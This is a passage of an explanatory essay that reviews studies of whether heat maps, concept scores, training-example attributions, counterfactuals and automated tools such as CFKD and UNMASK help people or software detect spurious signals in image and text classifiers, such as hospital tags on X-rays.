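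The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own guide. The two models' heat maps therefore looked quite different even without a tag. The researchers still concluded that the heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion for some kinds of explanation.

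Their conclusion is still plausible for people. An engineer normally has one model and no sound version of it for comparison. Even with heat maps from both, a difference between the maps would not show the engineer which model was flawed, or that a tag was responsible. Two sound models trained from different random starts may also produce different maps, and comparing those maps would show how much difference to expect when nothing is wrong.

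Concept-based explanations had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test concepts that a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and sound models. When the researchers also tested a "tag" or "stripe" concept, TCAV showed that the flawed model relied on it and did not falsely flag sound models. TCAV missed the blur even when they tested for it.

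One method that finds concepts automatically did not reliably solve this problem. It cuts images into segments and treats similar segments as a concept, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influential training examples could make a flawed model look better. When a test image had the spurious signal, more of the most influential training images had it too, which helps someone who is already looking for it. But more of them also came from the same class as the test image, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good explanation. For example, a reader who checks the list for a young child's X-ray would find more X-rays of other young children if the model was flawed.

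### Why an untagged X-ray shows so little

A heat map can only highlight something that is in the image. If an X-ray has no tag, even a model that relies on tags has to use something else, such as the bones, and an accurate heat map will highlight the bones. The heat map doesn't show what the model would do if the same X-ray had a tag.

To see the flaw, an inspector has to choose an image that contains the signal and ask about the right class. Many methods explain the score for one class at a time, so a heat map of the evidence for "after puberty" may not highlight a tag that the model associates with younger children.

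The chance of choosing a suitable image depends on where the images come from. If 2% of them have the tag, someone who examines 20 at random has about a one in three chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). However, a developer will often use images from the same source as the training data, where one whole age group may have the tag. The cause-for-concern measure leaves out such images, so it describes a rather unfavourable situation. A developer who sees many tagged X-rays mainly has to recognise that the highlighted tag is a problem, which is difficult when sound models highlight it too.

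Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which might avoid part of this difficulty. A program that alters an untagged X-ray until the model predicts "before puberty" could add a tag, revealing a signal the inspector had never seen. The dermatologists who compared altered photographs found unexpected effects of background skin in roughly this way, though it is unclear how many of their findings were false alarms. The people who judged Peeky and Stretchy also did well with counterfactuals, but they knew which attributes to consider.

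### Does it help to tell people what might be wrong?

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants examined dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying them. They saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The researchers told a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals.

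The table shows the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result in the comparison with people who saw only predictions.

| What people saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: flawed model | Told: sound model | Told: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

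No explanation led people who were unaware of the flaws to reject the models, whose median ratings never fell below 3. Among people who knew about the flaws, only those given TCAV, a concept-based method, rejected the models, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective for detecting unknown flaws.

Uninformed people who saw heat maps or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The difference is a small sign that the explanations helped people detect the flaw, though a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

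Telling people about spurious signals did not widen this gap. For TCAV, the medians were 4 and 3 without the information and 3 and 2 with it. Informed people seem to have become stricter towards both models without getting better at telling them apart. Stricter judgments can still be useful if approving a flawed model is much worse than rejecting a sound one.

When participants saw influential training images, their median rating was 3 in every condition, so there is no sign that the images helped them tell the models apart. Uninformed participants gave the sound model a lower median rating with these images than with predictions alone, so the images may only have made them less willing to recommend any model.

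All of these differences are uncertain. There were 16 combinations of explanation, model and instructions, so if each of the 200 people had given only one rating, each combination would have had 12 or 13 ratings. Some people rated more than one model, so the numbers may be larger, but Adebayo and colleagues do not report them. With 13 ratings, the median is the seventh in order, so one person changing a rating from 4 to 3 can move it by a whole point.

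Medians on a five-point scale also hide disagreement. A median of 3 can mean that everyone was unsure, or that nearly half the group wanted to reject the model and nearly half wanted to approve it. In a company where one tester's objection can stop a release, a divided group might be enough to stop a flawed one. The reported tests also compared explanations with predictions alone, separately for each model. Checking whether an explanation lowered the flawed model's rating by more than the sound model's would test detection more directly.

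Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge. Sparse autoencoders, one method it discusses, split a network's internal activity into many separate features. They have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data unlike the training data.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

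Heat maps did much better in a later version of the husky and wolf experiment. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also trained a classifier that relied on the background. But they put different people in each group, included a group without explanations, and measured understanding instead of trust.

Each of the 242 participants went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. They saw heat maps only while studying. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so someone who always guessed the correct animal would score about 50%.

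To check whether people do better merely because a heat map makes them pay more attention, Colin and colleagues showed one group heat maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. They repeated the experiment with two other tasks, identifying leaves from two plant families and telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds, for five of the eight groups.

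| What people saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad all significantly improved people's guesses. Grad-CAM marks broad regions that matter to a late layer of the network, and Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the output changes. These improvements are much stronger evidence that heat maps can teach people about a bias than the original experiment was, because a second look or extra attention cannot explain them.

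The husky and wolf task still does not test detection, because every participant studied a biased classifier and nobody had to say whether it was fit for use. Participants also knew they had to work out how the classifier decides, and because half of its predictions were wrong, they could quickly see that it was not simply recognising the animals. An engineer who sees a model get 95% of its cases right has much less reason to look for a strange rule.

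None of the heat maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there, such as an animal's colour rather than its shape. In support of this, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. By this standard, a hospital tag should be fairly easy to spot with a heat map, and a slight blur very hard.

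They also compared each method's usefulness to people with its score on a standard automated test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the classifier's output falls. Methods that scored well were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. Developers who choose a heat map by such tests may therefore not get the one that helps their colleagues most.

### Doctors with a biased assistant

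A flaw matters most when someone relies on the model's advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied this reliance in 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

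The clinicians judged two cases on their own and six with predictions from an AI model. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. A randomly chosen half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article about the study, the explanations of the biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

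On their own, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed with the AI.

| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the accuracy points lost to the biased model, and this was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have recovered more than half of the loss, but a full recovery is unlikely. Explanations also raised accuracy by about 1.5 points with the standard model, so there is little sign that they helped specifically by exposing the bias.

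The study measured whether clinicians made the right diagnosis, not whether they noticed the bias. Some may have seen the highlighted bones, distrusted the prediction and still got the diagnosis wrong. Others may not have realised that bones were the problem, because the ribs overlap the lungs in a chest X-ray and clinicians could easily mistake a bright patch there for a sign of lung disease. Asking clinicians what they thought the model was using would have distinguished these possibilities.

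Heat maps may also add little once doctors have a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heat maps were added, but the second gain was not significant. In another study from the review, 118 people without medical expertise reported better understanding and more trust with counterfactual images than with two kinds of heat map, though more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

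### Very different models with the same score

Some attribution methods have a mathematical limit that no amount of training for readers would remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved it for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
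- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and many people choose them partly for that reason. An example with a single feature shows how completeness can mislead. Suppose a model's output depends only on the brightness of a mark on an X-ray, from 0 to 10. The mark has a brightness of 5 in the X-ray being explained, and the baseline is two images, one with a brightness of 0 and one with 10. Because there is only one feature, its score has to be the output at 5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 10.

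| Model | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

Small changes to the mark strongly affect Model A's output but not Model B's, yet the mark's score is 0 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B. Someone who reads a score of 0 as "the model does not use this mark here" would get both models wrong. The score is calculated correctly, but it depends on images far from this one, and the question is how the model behaves on images close to it.

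The theorem generalises this. Suppose that someone wants to know whether a model reacts to changes in a feature within some range of its current value, and decides only from the feature's score. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values on both sides of that range, and the baseline includes some of the values outside it.
2. The possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in any of the ways being tested within the range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

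Then, for any rule that turns scores into a verdict,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the rule's hit rate on the flawed model that is hardest to detect. Specificity is the share of sound models it clears in the worst case, so 1 − specificity is its highest false-alarm rate. The inequality means that the guaranteed hit rate never exceeds the highest false-alarm rate, so a person could do equally well by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin.

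The proof works like the example. One can always change a model's behavior outside the range to give the feature any score, without changing its behavior inside the range. So for every model that reacts to the mark, there is another with the same score that does not.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to every model or method. Additive models like the one that scored Ines are too simple to meet the second assumption, and the attribution of −6 points to gender in her case was correct. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes. It does not cover LIME or SmoothGrad either, so it cannot explain why people shown SmoothGrad explanations failed to reject the flawed dog-breed classifiers.

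The awkward models in the proof might also be rare in ordinary training. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the model's output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which features affected the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

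The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. Nobody needs to know whether one pixel matters, and a method that is unreliable for single pixels could still highlight a whole hospital tag. The results for tabular data are more relevant to loan and bail decisions, where one feature can be a person's race or income.

Correlated features can also make explanations unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete all at once. This matters for proxies, which are by definition correlated with a protected attribute. If gender and college carry much of the same information, two equally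 accurate models may rely on them to different degrees. An auditor who sees college at the top of one ranking may then find it much lower after the lender retrains the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the feature changed. This can answer the question more reliably than a complicated attribution. Adebayo and colleagues did essentially this to check that their models used the tag, but they could add a tag to each X-ray only because they already knew about it.

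## Can software find flaws that people miss in explanations?

When people overlook a flaw, the explanation may contain no trace of it, or it may contain a trace that they cannot see. In the second case, software might detect what people miss. We cannot tell which case applies from the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which uninformed people did not reject flawed dog-breed classifiers.

### Training a classifier on explanations

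In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the person with a second machine-learning model, a classifier that receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether the model being explained is flawed. The score is the share of correct predictions. About half of the explanations come from sound models, so guessing or calling every model flawed would score about 50%.

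Cardozo and colleagues trained models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They planted a flaw in some models by adding a signal to the training images of one shape: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models from different random starts. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images.

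Suppose that heat maps highlight the corner for 80% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones. The best rule is to call a model flawed whenever its heat map highlights the corner. This rule is right for 80% of the flawed models and 70% of the sound ones, so its score is 75%.

In theory, the classifier's average loss also measures how much the two sets of explanations differ:

loss ≈ 1 − D(flawed, sound)

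D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if flawed and sound models produce each explanation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. The formula holds only for a classifier that is close to the best possible. Cardozo and colleagues found that classifiers were rarely that good, so they report accuracy instead. A low score may therefore just mean that the classifier failed to find a pattern.

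They tested one method of each kind: Integrated Gradients for heat maps, a training-point method that adds up each example's effects during training, and a program that extracts concepts from the network's internal activity. The figures in brackets are for images that had no signal and showed a shape the signal did not predict.

| Shapes | Planted signal | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
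|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Square | 80% (59%) | 89% (86%) | 72% (58%) |
| Flat | Stripe | 83% (69%) | 88% (83%) | 71% (60%) |
| Flat | Noise | 72% (61%) | 80% (71%) | 74% (65%) |
| 3D | Square | 100% (100%) | 68% (62%) | 60% (56%) |
| 3D | Stripe | 100% (100%) | 87% (84%) | 72% (64%) |
| 3D | Noise | 99% (98%) | 70% (65%) | 57% (57%) |

The bracketed figures, which are the most surprising, suggest that a model that relies on tags may use the bones slightly differently from a sound one, even when an X-ray has no tag. The classifier was almost always right on these images, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3D heat maps that would help a person. This is only their impression, because they did not test any people.

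The result is of limited use for unknown flaws because the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal it later had to detect. A hospital that could train 70 models with a particular flaw would already know about that flaw. Training the classifier on models that relied on squares and testing it on models that relied on stripes would be much closer to detecting an unknown flaw. Even if the classifier correctly flagged a model, it would not show an engineer what was wrong.

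### High marks for random heat maps

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare heat maps. They made artificial heat maps that highlighted exactly the right areas, and others that were pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, where higher is better, and the noise scored 0.965. The new score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise, which is easy to recognise as a failure because guessing gives 50%.

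The older measures also need a different definition of similarity for each kind of explanation, so a value of 0.6 for heat maps cannot be compared with 0.6 for training examples.

The criticism is a fair reason not to treat the older numbers as scores out of one. The numbers still have some meaning, because the known-signal measure was much lower for the blurred backgrounds than for the tags. The criticism does not affect the experiment with 200 people, because their ratings did not depend on any similarity measure.

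### Simulated participants

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, apply the same idea to user studies in general. They simulate a participant by training a model on the information participants would see and the correct answers, then test it on new cases. In one task, the simulated participant predicts whether another model was trained on faulty data, such as data with missing values replaced by the average. The cases come from many datasets and models, so it cannot memorise one of them.

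The purpose of the simulations is to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. Chen and colleagues compared their simulations with earlier user studies and a new one of their own. When one explanation made simulated participants much more accurate than another did, it also made people much more accurate.

They warn against using simulated accuracy to predict human accuracy, partly because the simulation leaves out people's cognitive biases. It also leaves out most of what people know. A radiologist does not need labelled examples to realise that letters in the corner of an X-ray do not indicate bone age. Simulated participants may therefore be better than people at finding faint patterns but worse at recognising absurd ones.

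In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three kinds of artificial signal in chest X-rays and compared five post hoc methods with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and Sun and colleagues concluded that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues did not include SHAP among the heat-map methods they tested, so the two results are compatible. But Sun and colleagues ran an automatic test with known signals, and a radiologist who expected nothing unusual might still overlook what the explanation highlighted.

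### A suspicion written as code

Other programs suggest a specific flaw and then test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this for text classifiers, including ones that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The program has four main steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any example. Other steps correct the code and remove duplicates.
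2. **Check the data.** The program keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the training data and again in another part. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contains a negation word.
3. **Compare prediction rates.** The program finds examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually goes with. It then checks whether the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does for examples without the pattern.
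4. **Remove the pattern.** A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

Suppose 200 sentence pairs contain a negation word but no contradiction, and the classifier wrongly predicts a contradiction for 30 of them (15%). If it does so for only 5% of pairs without negation, it may be relying on negation. But pairs with negation may just be harder to understand, so the fourth step compares each pair with its own rewritten version. A pattern counts as used only if the average fall from original to rewrite exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

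The language model generated 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the first step. The program selected ten of these for testing and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model. The table shows four of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average change after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half of their words | Follows | 3.18 | −13.2 points | Both |
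| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where the models do not use a strong pattern in the data. This is weak evidence, because the average fall was nearly as large as for negation. The fall was not significant, but the test used only 27 examples, compared with 421 for negation. The third row is much better evidence for their point, because the same rewritten sentences had a clear effect on BERT and almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). No one could have told from the data alone which model used the pattern.

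It is also unclear how well the program would find a flaw that nobody has described before. Researchers had already published the word-overlap and negation shortcuts, and GPT-4o, the language model that proposed them, was probably trained on some of that research. The program misses anything that is hard to write as a line of code, such as a bias about topic or style.

In the only direct human check, one graduate-level reviewer audited 100 rewritten examples and found that the rewriting had preserved the correct label in 94 and removed the pattern in 98. Nobody tested whether people who see the final list judge classifiers more accurately. The list would be cheap to produce, since one full run on the sentence task cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

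### Is this person smiling?

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a method for images that does not need a list of suspicions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), works as follows:

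1. A program alters each training image until the classifier puts it in the other class.
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, compares the original with the altered image and judges whether it now really belongs to the other class.
3. If it does not, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. The program retrains the classifier on the larger dataset and can then repeat the process.

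In one experiment, a classifier had to recognise smiles, but the copyright tag in the corner was usually bolder on photographs of smiling people. When the program altered a photograph of a serious face, it often made the tag bolder and left the mouth unchanged. A teacher would still label the altered photograph "not smiling". This would add a serious face with a bold tag to the training data, where that combination had been rare.

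The teacher does not have to suspect the tag or even notice it. The teacher only has to judge whether a person is smiling, which is far easier than judging whether anything is wrong with a classifier. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist would only have to say whether the altered hand still looked like that of an 11-year-old. This is a promising way to find flaws when people do not know what to look for.

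The share of altered images that the teacher accepts could also serve as a warning sign. If the teacher accepts only 20 of 100, the classifier is probably changing its answers for the wrong reasons. But a sound classifier could get a low share if the program generates poor images. Bender and colleagues used this share to choose between retrained versions of a classifier, so their work does not show how often a low share would be a false alarm.

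The method has hardly been tested with human teachers. In most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. A developer who had such data could train a good classifier on it directly, so the oracle is only a stand-in for an expert. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on artificial images, where the task was to tell whether a small square was dark or bright. The human teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. Judging a square's brightness is much easier than judging altered tissue, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that checking thousands of images by hand is impractical.

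### Repairing a flaw without naming it

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of repairing image classifiers. They made the task hard by using only 1,000 images for most datasets, very few of which broke the misleading pattern. In the first version of each dataset, for example, the training images included only eight bright squares with the "wrong" background.

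The table shows two of the alternatives. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, such as smiling faces with a faint tag. RR-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the misleading feature, much as TCAV does for a concept, and penalises the network for reacting to it. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new images, averaged over the four combinations of class and misleading feature.

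| Task | Misleading feature | Before repair | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Boldness of the tag | 51.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer, first version | Hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, second version | Hospital | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
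| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine comparisons. It received less information about the flaw than the other methods, which needed labels showing which images had the misleading feature. But its oracle was trained on balanced data, which is a large advantage. Delzer and Bender both worked on the 2025 paper as well, and many of the figures in the two papers are identical, so this is not an independent replication.

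CFKD's failure on the second cancer dataset raises doubts about using it with ordinary developers as teachers. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images and could not work out what had gone wrong, because judging them requires a pathologist's knowledge. Accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2% in this test.

When the labels are missing, developers can try to find the misleading feature with SpRAy, a program that groups images by the similarity of their heat maps. A person then works out what the images in each group have in common. Delzer and Bender got nearly perfect groups for the artificial squares but no usable ones for blond hair. In the smiling dataset, the program assigned bold tags to 30 photographs of serious faces, and only 20% of these tags were correct.

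Fully automatic grouping almost never worked. Delzer and Bender usually had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on a plot, and they doubt that someone who did not know the flaw in advance could get the same results. SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar and some faces by background colour. These groupings were distractions in this study, but an engineer looking for unknown flaws might have wanted to investigate them.

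All these accuracy figures measure repair, not detection. A developer can improve a classifier with CFKD and never learn that it relied on a tag. That may be enough for a company that only wants a better product, but an auditor deciding whether a lender discriminated needs to know which feature was responsible.

### People looking at groups of mistakes

Slice discovery gives people a larger role in naming the flaw. Software finds slices, which are groups of similar examples on which a model makes many mistakes, and people suggest what the examples in each slice share.

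Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 people and a model that detects objects in photographs. Participants saw 40 slices, or groups of images, from two slice discovery programs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The programs helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but participants still struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a group of images.

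This test is more realistic than asking whether a model relies on a named feature, because participants had to come up with the hypothesis themselves. A developer can check a hypothesis by collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the model's accuracy on them. Without that check, people may settle on a feature that the images share by chance, as someone looking at five tagged X-rays might.

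Slice discovery also depends on the model's mistakes, and a model that relies on a tag may make few of them on test data from the same hospitals. CFKD avoids this by generating images that break the pattern the model relies on, but there is much less evidence from people that it works.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their program to classifiers that detect toxic online comments. It confirmed ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa, including religious keywords, words for racial groups, frequent use of "you", and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The insults had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 percentage points in one run. Because the program often removed several patterns at once, this figure may overstate the effect of the insults alone.

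The program treated both mentions of a religion and insults as spurious reasons to call a comment toxic. Most people would object to the first, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. As with the hate-speech classifier that reacted to "white", a person has to judge whether the reaction is sensible.

In film reviews, the program also proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but removing them barely changed the classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. By the same reasoning, insults should not have been on the list for toxic comments. A person reading the ten patterns could probably correct the list in seconds.

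People may also need to add to the list. The dataset's creators had marked eight identity groups, and the program's patterns covered six of them but not "male" or "female". An auditor who relied only on the program would not have tested for bias involving those two words.

The follicle images show why this judgement can require expert knowledge. Growing follicles are larger on average, and sorting the 1,507 images by size alone would classify 82% of them correctly. But Bender and colleagues count size as misleading, because biologists define the stage by the layers of cells around the egg. The images come from a test of whether chemicals given to rats harm the ovaries of their offspring. If a chemical made follicles smaller without changing their stage, a classifier that relied on size would miscount them, and the test result could be wrong.
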